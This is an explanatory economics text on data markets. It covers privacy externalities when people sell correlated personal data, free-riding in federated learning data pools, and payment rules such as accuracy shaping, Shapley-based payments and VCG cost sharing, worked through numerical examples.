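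Stability returns if every group has to split its revenue equally. Firm 3's offer no longer attracts firm 1, because the two would share the whole market equally and firm 1 already gets half. In general, a stable grouping can be built by first forming the group that can guarantee the most revenue per member, then repeating this with the remaining firms until none are left. If some other group tried to break away, whichever of its members had joined a group first would have no reason to leave, because the breakaway group could have formed at that point and offered no more revenue per member.

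This remedy is demanding because firms that break away must split their revenue equally too. It also requires competitors to pool the money they earn from customers, which competition authorities might treat as a cartel.

Tang and colleagues tested how easily a computer could find stable exchanges when customers all choose the most accurate firm. They divided records on California house prices among 12 simulated firms, each of which had only some of the variables needed to predict prices. Their algorithm starts with all the firms and repeatedly removes the least accurate one. It found a stable exchange in all 30 trials, and in 89% of 200 trials with randomly generated firms. It took less than 0.015 seconds with up to 30 firms. Stable exchanges can therefore be easy to compute, but the trials didn't test whether real competitors would agree to them, since the firms didn't bargain and their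 accuracy came from a formula fitted to the housing data.

### Is the harm a loss to society?

Market shares in Tang and colleagues' model always add up to 100%, so whatever one firm loses, another gains. But excluding a firm from the exchange can still leave customers worse off by reducing the accuracy available to them. In the first three-firm example, full sharing gives every firm an accuracy of 2, while the stable exchange, which excludes firm 3, gives firms 1 and 2 an accuracy of only 1.

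Hossain and Chen's welfare measure counts only the buyers, so it leaves out consumers and treats the money paid to sellers as a loss. Suppose a retailer can pay 20 for existing data that would improve its service. It would gain 100 in profit, all of it from competitors, and consumers would gain 30. With α = 1, the retailer would have to pay another 100 for the harm to its competitors, so it would not buy the data. Without the purchase, the retailers as a group are better off by 20, but the seller loses 20 and consumers lose 30, so society as a whole is worse off by 30.

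Now suppose the data only helps one trader take 100 from others, and producing it costs 20. If the charge keeps anyone from producing the data, society saves 20. The harm to competitors is 100 in both cases, so a platform that measures only that harm can't tell which purchases it should discourage.

Some data purchases also reduce the total gain from trading. In *Open data and financial market quality*, data on trades unrelated to an asset's value makes a given trade move the price further, which raises the cost of trading without making prices more accurate. A monopolist that also sells information about the asset's value withholds this data because releasing it would reduce the value of its main product. Competing sellers release both kinds. Restricting sales therefore makes trading cheaper but leaves prices less informative, because only one trader knows the asset's value.

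Evidence from China is consistent with this trade-off. In March 2023, regulators ended an exclusive agreement between a bond data platform and one of the country's six major bond brokers. Compared with bonds the broker had not covered, the bonds it had covered then traded at prices closer to the values implied by a pricing model, but their turnover fell. This fall isn't necessarily a loss to society, since some of the missing trades may only have moved money between traders.

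Limits on sales can also affect whether anyone produces the data. *Markets for Information* finds that firms typically invest too little in acquiring information that is costly to acquire and useful to competitors. A rule that lets only disinterested third parties sell the information makes this underinvestment worse. A monopolist can reach the efficient outcome by selling different information to different buyers, but only if other sellers can't enter the market.

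## Why may people sell personal data for less than the harm it causes?

People who sell data can also harm one another. Someone who sells a DNA test result reveals something about their siblings, and a shopping history reveals something about people with similar tastes. The buyer doesn't pay for the harm to these other people. The price falls as more people sell, because anyone who refuses has less privacy left to protect.

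### Two people with similar traits

Suppose a platform wants to know how much each of two people would pay for a holiday. The squared correlation between the two amounts is 0.9, so learning the exact value of one removes 90% of the platform's uncertainty about the other. Each person values full privacy at 1.5, and the platform gains 1 for each person whose amount it knows exactly. If the platform removes only part of its uncertainty about a person, its gain and that person's privacy loss are proportionally smaller.

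At the social optimum neither person sells, because full knowledge of a person harms that person by 1.5 and is worth only 1 to the platform. With only one person, the market would reach the optimum, because the person would ask for 1.5 and the platform would decline.

When one of two people sells their data, the platform gets 90% of the information about the other. The second person has only 10% left to protect, which is worth 0.15 to them, so they accept that price. The first person reasons the same way about the second. Both may therefore sell, for 0.30 in total, while losing 3 in privacy. The platform gains 2, so society loses 1.

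*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that accepting a low price for one's data is rational once others have disclosed most of what it would reveal, so neither person is undervaluing their privacy. Both people also own their data and sell it freely, so ownership alone does not prevent the loss.

However, at these prices it is also an equilibrium for both people to refuse. If the other person refuses, selling means giving up privacy worth 1.5 for a payment of 0.15. The bad outcome therefore occurs only if each person expects the other to sell. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the platform gets whichever equilibrium it prefers.

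The platform does not need that assumption here. If it offers one person slightly more than 1.5, that person will sell regardless of what the other person does. The platform gains 1 from knowing the seller's data and 0.9 from what it infers about the other person, so its profit after paying the seller is about 0.4. The other person loses 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and receives nothing, so the net loss to society is 0.95.

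Expectations matter more when people value privacy highly. If each expects the other to sell, the platform pays each of them a tenth of their privacy value, so it can profit if that value is below 10. If each expects the other to refuse, the platform has to pay one of them their full privacy value, which is unprofitable once that value exceeds 1.9.

### How leaked information lowers the price

Acemoglu and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of users. They define the leaked information about a user as the reduction in the average squared error of the platform's estimate of that user's trait. The platform gains 1 per unit of leaked information, and user i loses vᵢ per unit. Payments only move money around, so the total benefit to society is

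(1 − v₁) × leak about user 1 + (1 − v₂) × leak about user 2 + …

Leaked information is submodular, meaning that one person's sale adds less to what the platform knows about them when more of the others have already sold. The platform only has to pay for this addition. In the model, traits are normally distributed and each user's data is their trait plus random noise with a variance of 1. The price formula then simplifies to

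price = v × R²/(1 + R),

where R is the platform's remaining uncertainty about the user, measured as a variance, after everyone else's sales.

Suppose again that v is 1.5 and the squared correlation is 0.9, and let each trait have a variance of 1. If only one user sells, R is 1 and the price is 0.75. If both sell, each one's noisy data reduces the uncertainty about the other to 0.55, and the price per person falls to about 0.29. The platform then pays about 0.59 in total for both users' data, less than the 0.75 it would pay for one user's. With two such users, the total for both is less than the price for one whenever the squared correlation is above about 0.72.

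### When is the market inefficient?

Users who value their privacy at 1 or less always sell their data in equilibrium. These sales are efficient if the data reveals nothing about people who value privacy more highly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is efficient if the data of every user with a value above 1 is uncorrelated with everyone else's.

If a user who values privacy highly is correlated with someone who values it less, the equilibrium is inefficient once the high values are high enough. Suppose, in the noiseless example, that Ann values her privacy at 0.5 and Bob values his at 5. The platform buys Ann's data, which also reveals 90% of the information about Bob and lowers his privacy by 4.5. It then offers Bob 0.50 for the rest. The rest is worth only 0.10 to the platform, but Ann's price falls from 0.50 to 0.05 once Bob sells, so buying his data is still profitable.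 Together, Ann and Bob lose 5.5 in privacy, while the platform gains 2.

If the privacy-minded users' data is correlated only with one another's, the market is inefficient when they place an intermediate value on privacy, as in the first example. When they place a very high value on it, the platform can't afford to buy data from any of them.

Closing the market can be an improvement even when correlations are weak. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten people. Everyone in the first group values privacy at 0.9, and the correlation within each group is 0.05. According to one of their conditions, if the correlation between the groups is 0.1 and the second group values privacy at 3.5, the market does more harm than good. A person's trait explains only 1% of the variation in the trait of someone in the other group, but these small amounts of information add up. The calculation also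 counts the platform's entire gain as a benefit to society, so the net harm would be greater if some of that gain came at the expense of other businesses.

### Competing platforms and possible remedies

A second platform may not help. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of competition, users choose between two platforms, and each platform's service improves as more people join it. Some users who don't mind selling their data may still move to the other platform so that fewer people's data reveals things about them. Users then lose some of the benefit of sharing a platform, and the platforms lose information that was worth more to them than to the users. The total benefit can therefore be lower than under monopoly. But if the benefit of sharing a platform is large enough, there is an efficient equilibrium with everyone on one platform, and competition can do better than monopoly.

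A tax that differs from person to person could reach the social optimum by blocking only the harmful sales, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy and how each person's data correlate with other people's. A uniform tax discourages useful sales as well as harmful ones. It is sure to help only when closing the market would help, because it can then be set high enough to stop all sales.

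Acemoglu and colleagues propose a scheme called decorrelation. A trusted mediator collects everyone's data and removes from the sellers' data whatever would help predict the traits of people who refuse to sell. Someone who refuses then loses no privacy, so the platform has to pay each seller for their whole loss. In the first example, it would have to pay 1.5 per person for information worth 1, so no trade would happen.

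Decorrelation leaves the leaked information about sellers unchanged when everyone sells, but not in general, contrary to the paper's claim. If the platform knew Ann's trait exactly, it would also know 90% about Bob, so protecting Bob means hiding 90% of the information about Ann. Decorrelation still prevents harmful trades, but it preserves fewer useful ones than the paper suggests.

### Why a crowd's data can cost less than one person's

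*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) derives the value of privacy from prices, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues take it as given. In the 2020 paper's model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to charge more to people willing to pay more. The consumers also see the pooled data, from which they can learn about their own tastes.

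Let G be the share of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that the data explains. The producer pays G/4 per consumer for the data, and the intermediary has to pay each consumer

3/8 × (G with everyone's data − G without this consumer's data).

Suppose a new product is worth the same to every consumer, but nobody knows exactly how much. Each has an independent impression of its worth, which explains 80% of the variation. The model's formulas then give these figures:

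| Consumers | Each one's loss before payment | Payment to each | Total paid to consumers | Producer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.00099 | 0.0099 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.0000094 | 0.00094 | 24.94 |

With one consumer, the data costs more than the producer will pay, so the intermediary doesn't buy it. With 100 consumers, the intermediary pays less than 0.001 in total for data that it sells for 24.94. The consumers lose about 27.5, so society is worse off by about 2.6.

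The total payment falls towards zero here because the consumers all have the same willingness to pay. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when tastes also differ, the total payment for anonymous data stays below a fixed limit, provided the errors in consumers' impressions are independent. But the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers.

This also weakens the objection that everyone might refuse. The intermediary can approach consumers one at a time, paying the first for their full loss and each later one less. The limit on the total payment grows with the logarithm of the number of consumers, so it is only about 15 times as high for a million consumers as for one.

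### When does the intermediary remove names?

Suppose one consumer holds out while the others sell. The producer predicts this consumer's willingness to pay from the others' data, and the prediction is the same whether or not that data has names attached. Attaching names therefore doesn't make holding out less attractive. But it lets the producer charge each participant a personal price, and the participants lose more from this than the producer gains. The intermediary would have to compensate them for that loss, so it earns more by removing the names.

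The result is different for data that helps the producer match products to tastes. Personal recommendations increase social surplus, the total gain from trade, so the intermediary does not anonymise the data. In the published version, Bergemann and colleagues state the general rule that the intermediary keeps identities private if and only if doing so increases social surplus. In large markets it may still reveal which group a consumer belongs to, such as a neighbourhood, so that the producer can charge different groups different prices.

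Anonymity doesn't prevent the harm in the table, because those consumers all have the same willingness to pay and the producer doesn't need their names.

### When one person's data helps others

A driver who shares their location helps other drivers avoid traffic jams. The economist Sarit Markovich accepts sharing her driving data with the navigation app Waze, which can suggest a new route during a trip, but her father is uncomfortable with it (Kellogg Insight, 2022). Suppose ten drivers each value their location privacy at 1, and each one's data is worth 0.3 to each of the other nine. If all share, each gains 2.7 and gives up 1. But any one of them can switch off location sharing to avoid giving up the 1 and still benefit from the others' data, and if they all do this, nobody gains anything.

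In a health data example from Bergemann and colleagues, patients differ in how much they need a treatment but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Comparing their impressions with one another's lets them separate their own need from the shared error. With many patients who each know very little at first, the model's formulas imply that each gains 0.125 if everyone shares. A patient who holds out while the others share gains 0.5, because the producer can't use that patient's data to set the price. The intermediary would therefore have to pay each patient 0.375, but the producer will only pay 0.25. The data goes unsold, even though selling it would make society better off by 0.375 per patient.

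Free-riding can also occur after people have shared their data. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) studies users who can have their data removed from a trained model. Each user would like to remove their own data for privacy and have the others leave enough in the model to keep it accurate.

Markovich and Yehezkel, in *For the public benefit*, find that platform control can be better than user control when the benefit to other users is high and people differ mainly in how much they mind the commercial use of their data.

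### What flips the sign

Correlation makes one person's data informative about another, but it doesn't determine whether the other person gains or loses. That depends on who learns from the data and what they do with it. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the effect on a consumer of everyone else's sharing is

1/2 × (what the consumer learns about their own taste) − 3/8 × (what the producer learns about the consumer).

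Both amounts are shares of the variation in the consumer's willingness to pay. The externality is positive when the first amount is more than three quarters of the second. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users never gain from what the platform learns about them, so the externality can't be positive in their model.

The price also depends on how much people's data overlaps. Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, compares two extremes. Data is perfectly substitutable if the firm learns nothing more from the last person once it has everyone else's data, and perfectly complementary if the firm learns nothing until it has everyone's. For example, a platform may need to know both a product's style and a buyer's taste to learn anything about whether the product suits the buyer.

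| | Substitutable data | Complementary data |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumers lose when the firm learns** | The firm pays nothing, and consumers bear the whole loss | The firm compensates every consumer in full |
| **Consumers gain when the firm learns** | The firm pays nothing, and consumers keep the whole gain | Consumers pay the firm their whole gain |

When data collection is harmful, people share too much data if their data overlaps. If their data is perfectly complementary, the firm has to compensate everyone for their loss, so it buys only when the total benefit is positive.

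When data collection is helpful, people don't always share too little. In the lower left cell, nobody will pay to have their data included, but nobody asks to be paid either, so the firm gets all the data. People share too little only if contributing also burdens them, as it does the drivers, and the buyer can't collect enough from those who benefit to compensate the contributors. Ichihashi finds that a firm free to design its data collection gathers at least the efficient amount, whatever consumers' preferences are. Such a firm can choose how people's data overlaps, whereas the overlap in the health example is fixed.

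*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) shows that the same disclosure can also help some people and harm others. Suppose an insurance policy is worth 3 to some customers and 1 to the rest. The insurer charges a customer 3 if it thinks the chance that the policy is worth 3 to them is above one third, and 1 otherwise. Data about a similar customer moves the insurer's estimate of that chance up or down by 0.06 with equal probability. If the estimate started at 0.30, the price rises from 1 to 3 half the time, and the customer loses 0.36 on average. If it started at 0.36, the price falls from 3 to 1 half the time, and the customer gains 0.30 on average.

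Sun concludes that letting customers veto the use of other people's records in setting their own price is better than a ban or no regulation. Ordinary consent rules don't provide this veto, because they only cover the data a person hands over. The externality also depends on the insurer's market power. It disappears under perfect competition, because prices don't respond to what sellers believe about a customer.

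### Do sellers care about other people's privacy?

The models assume that people ignore the harm their sales do to others. In *Keep them out of It!*, Friehe, Gerhards and Weber (2025) tested this in a large online experiment in which selling personal data could expose another participant to personalised prices. According to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants asked for about €0.60 more when their sale would cost the other person €2 on average, so they took account of only about 30% of the harm. They asked for about the same whether the harm was certain or had a 50% chance, which the researchers interpret as following a moral rule instead of weighing costs and benefits.

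Prompting participants to think about social norms reduced their willingness to sell by 10–12.5%. Telling participants what a peer had done influenced 27% of them, but on average made them more willing to sell.

The experimenters told participants about the harm, which a real platform has little reason to do. Concern for others may also have little effect once most people have sold. In the first example, if the other person has already sold, the platform knows everything about them, so a second sale does that person no further harm. A seller who cared only about actual harm would still accept 0.15, though one who followed a rule against exposing others might demand more.

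## Why do members of a data pool contribute too little?

In a data pool, several parties contribute data and all use the result. When their data overlaps, the more the others contribute, the less a member's own data adds, and the less reason that member has to pay for collecting any. Overlap has the opposite effect when similar people sell their data, because each sale makes the next person more willing to sell.

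Many pools use federated learning, which lets members train one model while keeping their own data. A central server sends the current model to every member. Each member improves it using its own records and sends back only the changes, which the server averages before starting another round. This way, hospitals can train a model to read scans without showing one another any patient records. But the finished model is as easy to copy as a dataset, and each hospital would rather the others collected and labelled the data.

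### Why only the cheapest member collects

The usual starting point is the model in Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*. All records are equally useful, every member receives the full joint model, and each decides how many records to collect. A member's utility is

accuracy of the joint model − cost per record × records it collects.

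If the pool holds m records, accuracy is A − 2√(k/m), or zero if that is negative. A is the best accuracy any amount of data could give, and k measures how hard the task is.

An extra record raises accuracy by √k/m^(3/2), so a member working alone collects until this falls to its cost per record, c. That gives

m = k^(1/3)/c^(2/3).

Suppose A is 0.95, k is 10 and c is 0.0001. The member collects 1,000 records at a cost of 0.1, gets an accuracy of 0.75, and is left with 0.65.

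A second member whose records cost twice as much would collect about 630 alone. In the pool, it already has the 1,000 records that the first member collects, so it collects none. The first member therefore gets no records from the second and has no reason to change how many it collects. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this happens in general: only the member with the lowest cost collects data, and it collects as much as it would alone.

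With eight equal members, the same reasoning determines the total but not who collects it. Nobody wants to add a record once the pool has 1,000, so eight members together collect what one would collect alone. For n members, Samuelson's condition, which adds up everyone's benefit from an extra record, is

n√k/m^(3/2) = c, so m = n^(2/3) × k^(1/3)/c^(2/3).

For eight members, n^(2/3) is 4, and the best total is 4,000 records.

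Karimireddy and colleagues call this free-riding catastrophic and say that it completely erodes the benefits of sharing. It does eliminate any gain in accuracy, which is 0.75 with or without the pool, but the members still save money. Separately they would have spent 0.8 on 8,000 records, and together they spend only 0.1.

The result is worse for hard tasks. A lone member can break even only if c is at most A³/(27k), or about 0.0032 here. (The paper gives A³/(3k), which doesn't follow from its own utility formula.) If records cost more than that for everyone, no member starts collecting, and the pool stays empty even when all of them together would gain. The exception is when costs are exactly equal. At about 0.0037 per record, a lone member would pay 0.33 for an accuracy of 0.28. If two members collect 45 records each, they get that accuracy for 0.17 apiece, and neither gains by collecting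 more or fewer.

### Giving free-riders a worse model

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, which ties the quality of the model a member receives to its contribution. A member that collects no more data than it would alone gets a model trained only on its own data. For each additional record, the server raises the model's accuracy by slightly more than the cost of collecting that record, so the member gains by collecting it. The increases stop when the member receives the full joint model, the best the server can offer.

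The server can weaken a model by adding noise or by training it on only part of the data. *Aequa* (Tastan et al., 2025) instead gives each member a wider or narrower version of the same neural network, depending on how much that member contributes.

With eight equal members, each collects m records, where

0.95 − 2√(10/(8m)) = 0.75 + 0.0001 × (m − 1,000).

This gives about 2,560 records each. The model's formulas imply the following totals for the four arrangements:

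| Arrangement | Records collected | Accuracy | Members' total benefit net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member works alone | 8,000 | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| Everyone gets the full model | 1,000 | 0.75 | 5.9 |
| Social optimum | 4,000 | 0.85 | 6.4 |
| Accuracy shaping | about 20,500 | 0.91 | 5.2 |

Accuracy shaping collects as much data as possible without leaving any member worse off than if they had worked alone. This is very different from maximising welfare. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that members always end up exactly as well off as they would have been alone. In this example, the last record collected is worth less to all eight members combined than a tenth of its cost, and they would be better off letting one another free-ride.

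The gain goes instead to whoever benefits from a more accurate model. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a government that makes developers of self-driving cars share their data to build better models, which could save the lives of people outside the pool. For the eight members above, accuracy shaping is better than free-riding if outsiders value the extra accuracy at more than 0.7.

A pool that serves only its members could use a milder version of the threat. Suppose the server gives the full model to anyone who brings 500 records, and a model trained only on the member's own data to anyone who brings fewer. If the others each bring 500, a member who does the same gets an accuracy of 0.85 at a cost of 0.05, which leaves 0.80. Its best alternative leaves 0.65 after costs, so it brings 500 too, and the pool reaches the optimum.

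Either way, the server threatens to withhold something that costs nothing to share. In equilibrium everyone contributes enough, so the server never carries out the threat. But a hospital with too few patients to meet its target would get a worse model, which would benefit nobody. The server must also know each member's costs. Karimireddy and colleagues extend the rule to cases where members' costs are hidden, though the server then bears some expense to get members to report them honestly.

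The case for accuracy shaping is stronger when the task is too hard for any member alone. At a cost of 0.01 per record, more than three times the highest cost at which a lone member would collect data, four members are enough for collection to start, and together they collect about 200 records. All four collecting nothing is still an equilibrium, unless the platform commits to contributing some data itself.

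Payments between members can also replace the threat. *Incentives in Federated Learning*, by Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, describes a scheme that subsidizes members who spend more on data than the average of the others and taxes those who spend less. The payments add up to zero. With eight equal members, the right tax or subsidy is seven eighths of the difference. Each member then pays an eighth of the pool's total cost no matter who collects the data, so they all want the pool to hold the optimal 4,000 records.

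### When members have different data

Records are rarely interchangeable. A scan from a children's hospital may be of little use to a hospital that mostly treats the elderly. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) trained models on mixtures of two people's handwriting, repeating each mixture 100 times. With the total amount of data fixed, the model read the first person's writing better as that person's share of the data rose. They then built a theory in which each member wants to keep its error on its own cases below some limit, with a given level of confidence, at the lowest cost. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues had earlier studied stable contributions in a similar setting in *One for One, or All for All*.

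Their main example has two members, Alice and Bob, and two types of case. Suppose 98% of Alice's cases are type A and 2% are type B, while Bob's proportions are the reverse. Each wants an error rate of at most 1%, with 96% confidence. Getting either type wrong would exceed that limit, so both need the pool to contain at least one example of each type. If Alice and Bob contribute one record each, the pool contains both types 96% of the time.

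This is an equilibrium, but so is a far worse outcome. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to collect 160 records to be 96% sure of finding a type B case. Bob then has all the data he needs, and Alice can't collect less without missing her target. The pool collects 160 records instead of 2, and this ratio grows without bound as the error limit gets stricter.

Sometimes no outcome is stable unless members choose at random. Procaccia and colleagues describe three members who each need at least a one-third chance of having a particular type of record. A member's own record is of the right type two thirds of the time. Member 1 can also rely on member 2's record, which is of the type member 1 needs one third of the time, just enough to meet the requirement. Member 2 can rely on member 3 in the same way, and member 3 on member 1. Each collects a record only if the member it relies on does not.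 If member 1 collects, member 3 doesn't, so member 2 must, and then member 1 should stop. If member 1 doesn't collect, member 3 must, so member 2 doesn't, and then member 1 should start.

Even the best equilibrium can be wasteful. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with a different example, which resembles a factory where at most one of Alice's many machines is faulty. A warning light comes on if any machine has a fault. Bob's work involves the light so rarely that he can ignore it and stay within his error limit, so he never contributes, and Alice has to inspect every machine. If Bob recorded whether the light was on, she would only need to inspect machines until she found the faulty one, if there was one.

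The waste in this example has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. By the formulas in the proof, if the tolerated error is one in a million and the required confidence is 95%, the equilibrium takes about 1.8 times as many records as necessary. The bad equilibrium in the two-type example seems more serious in practice, although Alice and Bob could avoid it just by talking to each other.

A planner could tell each member how much data to collect. Finding the plan that requires the fewest records is computationally hard, but Procaccia and colleagues give an efficient method that comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. In their handwriting tests, the method's plans required between 1.7 and 4.2 times the minimum number of records.

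The planner also has to learn what each member's data looks like, and a member might misdescribe its data to get a smaller quota. The proposed remedy, "pay what you contribute", gives each member the full cost of its records, plus or minus a fixed amount. Its quota then doesn't affect its finances, so it cares only about getting an accurate model, and honesty serves that best. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for two members and approximate plans of this kind, no other payment based on contributions makes honesty a member's best strategy.

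The drawback is that somebody has to fund the payments. The planner can recover some of the money through fixed membership fees, but tying a member's fee to that member's quota would give members a reason to lie again. The rule also assumes that the planner knows what a record costs each member.

### Why fair shares lead to too much data

Another approach is to pay members according to how much their data improves the model. The standard measure of this is the Shapley value. If members join the pool one at a time and each is credited with the value it adds on arrival, a member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders. These averages add up to the value of the whole pool. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, propose payments that bring every member's benefit to exactly its Shapley value, with the server breaking even.

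Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) show in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* that payments based on the Shapley value can make members contribute too much. The Shapley value averages what a member's data adds over every order in which members could join. In some of those orders the member joins early, when the pool has little data and an extra record is very useful. In the real pool, everyone else's data is already there, so the average overstates what another record is worth.

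A version of their model with three equal members shows the size of the effect. Let accuracy be 1 − 1/(1 + m), where m is measured in thousands of records, and let a thousand records cost 0.1875. The social optimum satisfies 3/(1 + m)² = 0.1875, so m is 3 and each member collects a thousand. At that point, the Shapley payments reward a further thousand records at the rate

1/(1 + 1)² + 1/(1 + 2)² + 1/(1 + 3)² ≈ 0.42,

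where the terms correspond to joining first, second and last. This is more than twice the cost, so the members keep going until each has about 1,880 records. Their total benefit net of cost is then 1.49, compared with 1.69 at the optimum and 1.46 with no payments at all. In this example, the payments replace too little data with too much and leave the members only slightly better off.

Alkarmi and colleagues compare this with a rule based on externalities, which adapts a 1979 design by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The rule reimburses members for the data they collect and charges each member for the data it uses at a rate equal to its own marginal benefit, as Lindahl prices do. Members propose quantities and prices for one another's data, but no member can influence the prices it faces. Every equilibrium reaches the social optimum, but the proof requires each member's data to benefit at least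 three members.

The externality rule does not satisfy reciprocity, the principle that members should get back what they contribute, as measured by the Shapley value. In one of Alkarmi and colleagues' calculations with unlike data, one member received 39% more than its Shapley value and another received 20% less. In a second calculation, where one member's data slightly harmed another's model, the most favoured member received 3.4 times its Shapley value.

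Even so, members may prefer the externality rule because it leaves nobody worse off than when training alone, as long as no member's data harms the others. The Shapley payments guarantee this when members are alike, but when their data differs, the payments can leave a member worse off than when training alone, even if its data helps everyone.

Under Shapley payments, members can also gain by splitting their data between fake accounts, as Qi and Zhu (2024) prove in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*. Suppose a pool is worth 8 with half a unit of data, 12 with one unit, 15 with one and a half, and 17 with two. Two members with one unit each have Shapley values of 8.5 each. If one of them opens a second account and puts half its data in each, the other's Shapley value falls to 8, the average of the 12, 7 and 5 it would add by joining first, second or third. The member with two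 accounts receives the other 9. The extra accounts also slow down training, because the server has more participants to coordinate.

Paying each account only what the pool would lose without it removes the temptation to split one account into two. An honest member then gets 17 − 12 = 5, while a member with two half-sized accounts gets 2 for each, or 4 in total. But these payments add up to only 10, so they no longer distribute the pool's full value of 17.

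The other weakness is that an exact calculation has to evaluate every possible subset of members. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) describes this as infeasible beyond about 20 members, a number that already produces more than a million subsets.

### Swapping record for record

Hospitals and universities often can't pay for data, because the law or their funders forbid it. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) argues that the Shapley value is in any case designed for resources that can't be copied, and proposes instead that every pair of members should benefit each other equally. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis give a simple rule of this kind, in which each pair of members swaps as many records as the smaller collector has. If one has 300 records and the other 500, each gives the other 300.

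This changes what a member loses by free-riding. If all eight members in the earlier example collect the same amount, a member that collects one record fewer loses eight records, its own and one from each of the others. A member that collects one record more gains only that record, since nobody else has an extra one to swap for it. Any total between 1,000 and 4,000 records, split equally among the members, is therefore an equilibrium. The lowest total is the same as with ordinary free-riding, and the highest is the social optimum.

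Hakim and colleagues give an efficient way to calculate the best equilibrium, and prove that no other contributions under the swapping rule would make one member better off without hurting another. If the platform can hold members to the calculated amounts, they have no reason to misreport their costs. Without enforcement, a member can pretend to want little data so that the platform asks the others to collect more. That member can then collect more than it said it would and swap for the others' larger collections.

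The reciprocity rule works less well when costs are very unequal. Suppose one member's records cost 0.0001 each and another's cost 0.0008. In the best equilibrium, the lower-cost member collects about 802 records and the higher-cost member 198. The higher-cost member sees only 397 of the 1,000 records, although copies of the rest would be free. Their combined benefit net of cost is 1.14. If the lower-cost member gave all its records away, it would collect 1,000, the other would collect none, and the total would be 1.40. In this case, the rule's restriction on copying does more harm than the free-riding it prevents.

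Swaps, subsidies and accuracy shaping all require someone to check what members contribute. In federated learning, the server receives changes to a model but not the records behind them, so a member could do careless work or invent data. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, propose paying each member according to how its model compares with another member's. Buyers in an earlier model similarly checked each source's readings against the others.

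### Simulations and real pools

Most of the evidence beyond the proofs comes from simulations. Alkarmi and colleagues had three simulated members train a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 400 images each. At a low cost per image, the Shapley and externality payments performed about equally well. When the cost was ten times higher, some members preferred to leave under the Shapley payments, which still gave slightly higher accuracy overall but lower welfare. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026), simulated members could adjust their contributions while training a model, also on handwritten digits. Their contributions settled at stable levels, and the joint model's performance remained competitive.

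The researchers chose the costs in these simulations and programmed the members to respond to them. The results therefore confirm that the formulas work with real training algorithms, but they can't show how much data actual hospitals or companies hold back.

In the MELLODDY project, a real data pool, large pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models for drug discovery without showing one another their proprietary data. Firms like these already have years of records from their own research, so the main deterrent to joining may be the risk of helping a competitor rather than the cost of collecting data, which is the focus of most of the economic models. If so, members could collect almost as much data as the pool needs but still withhold what they prefer to keep secret.

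Qi and Zhu also cite a study of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, which found that sharing data analytics among retailers increased their sales revenue by about 30%. This is good evidence that pooled data can be valuable, but weaker evidence about free-riding, because the platform records sales as they happen and a retailer can hardly withhold this data while continuing to sell there.

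## Can a payment rule make every buyer pay its share?

A fair split of the cost of shared data depends on what the data is worth to each buyer, which only the buyers know. Economists judge payment rules by four aims. The group should get the data whenever it is worth more than it costs (efficient provision). Buyers should have no reason to misstate their values (truthful reports), and nobody should be worse off for taking part (voluntary participation). The payments should also cover the cost (a balanced budget). For any three of these aims, there is a rule that achieves them, but in general no rule achieves all four.

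### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule achieves the first three. Suppose again that a table of purchase records is worth 9 to a bank, 6 to a retailer and 3 to a university, and costs 13 to produce. Each buyer reports a value, and the seller produces the table if the reports add up to at least 13. Each buyer pays the part of the cost that the others' reports don't cover. The retailer and the university report 9 between them, so the bank pays 13 − 9 = 4. The bank and the university report 12, so the retailer pays 13 − 12 = 1. The university pays nothing, because the other two report 15.

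The bank's report helps decide whether the seller produces the table, but doesn't affect the bank's price of 4. If the table is worth 9 to the bank, the bank wants it at that price, and an honest report leads the seller to produce it. If the table were worth only 3 to the bank, an honest report would stop the project, which the bank would prefer to paying 4.

The payments add up to only 5, which leaves 8 of the cost uncovered. Each buyer pays its own value minus the project's whole surplus of 5, or nothing if that is negative, so total payments fall as the surplus grows. If the table cost 17, the buyers would pay 8, 5 and 2, a total 2 short of the cost. If it cost 10, the bank would pay 1 and the others nothing.

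No rule can charge the bank more than 4 without giving it a reason to understate its value. Suppose a rule charged the bank 7 when the table is worth 9 to it. If the table were worth only 5 to the bank, the three values would add up to 14, so the seller should still produce it, and the bank would pay at most 5. The bank could therefore claim 5 and save at least 2. The same argument works for every value down to 4. Xi and Xie (2021) note in *Strength in Numbers* that this version of the rule has the smallest deficit in the VCG family.

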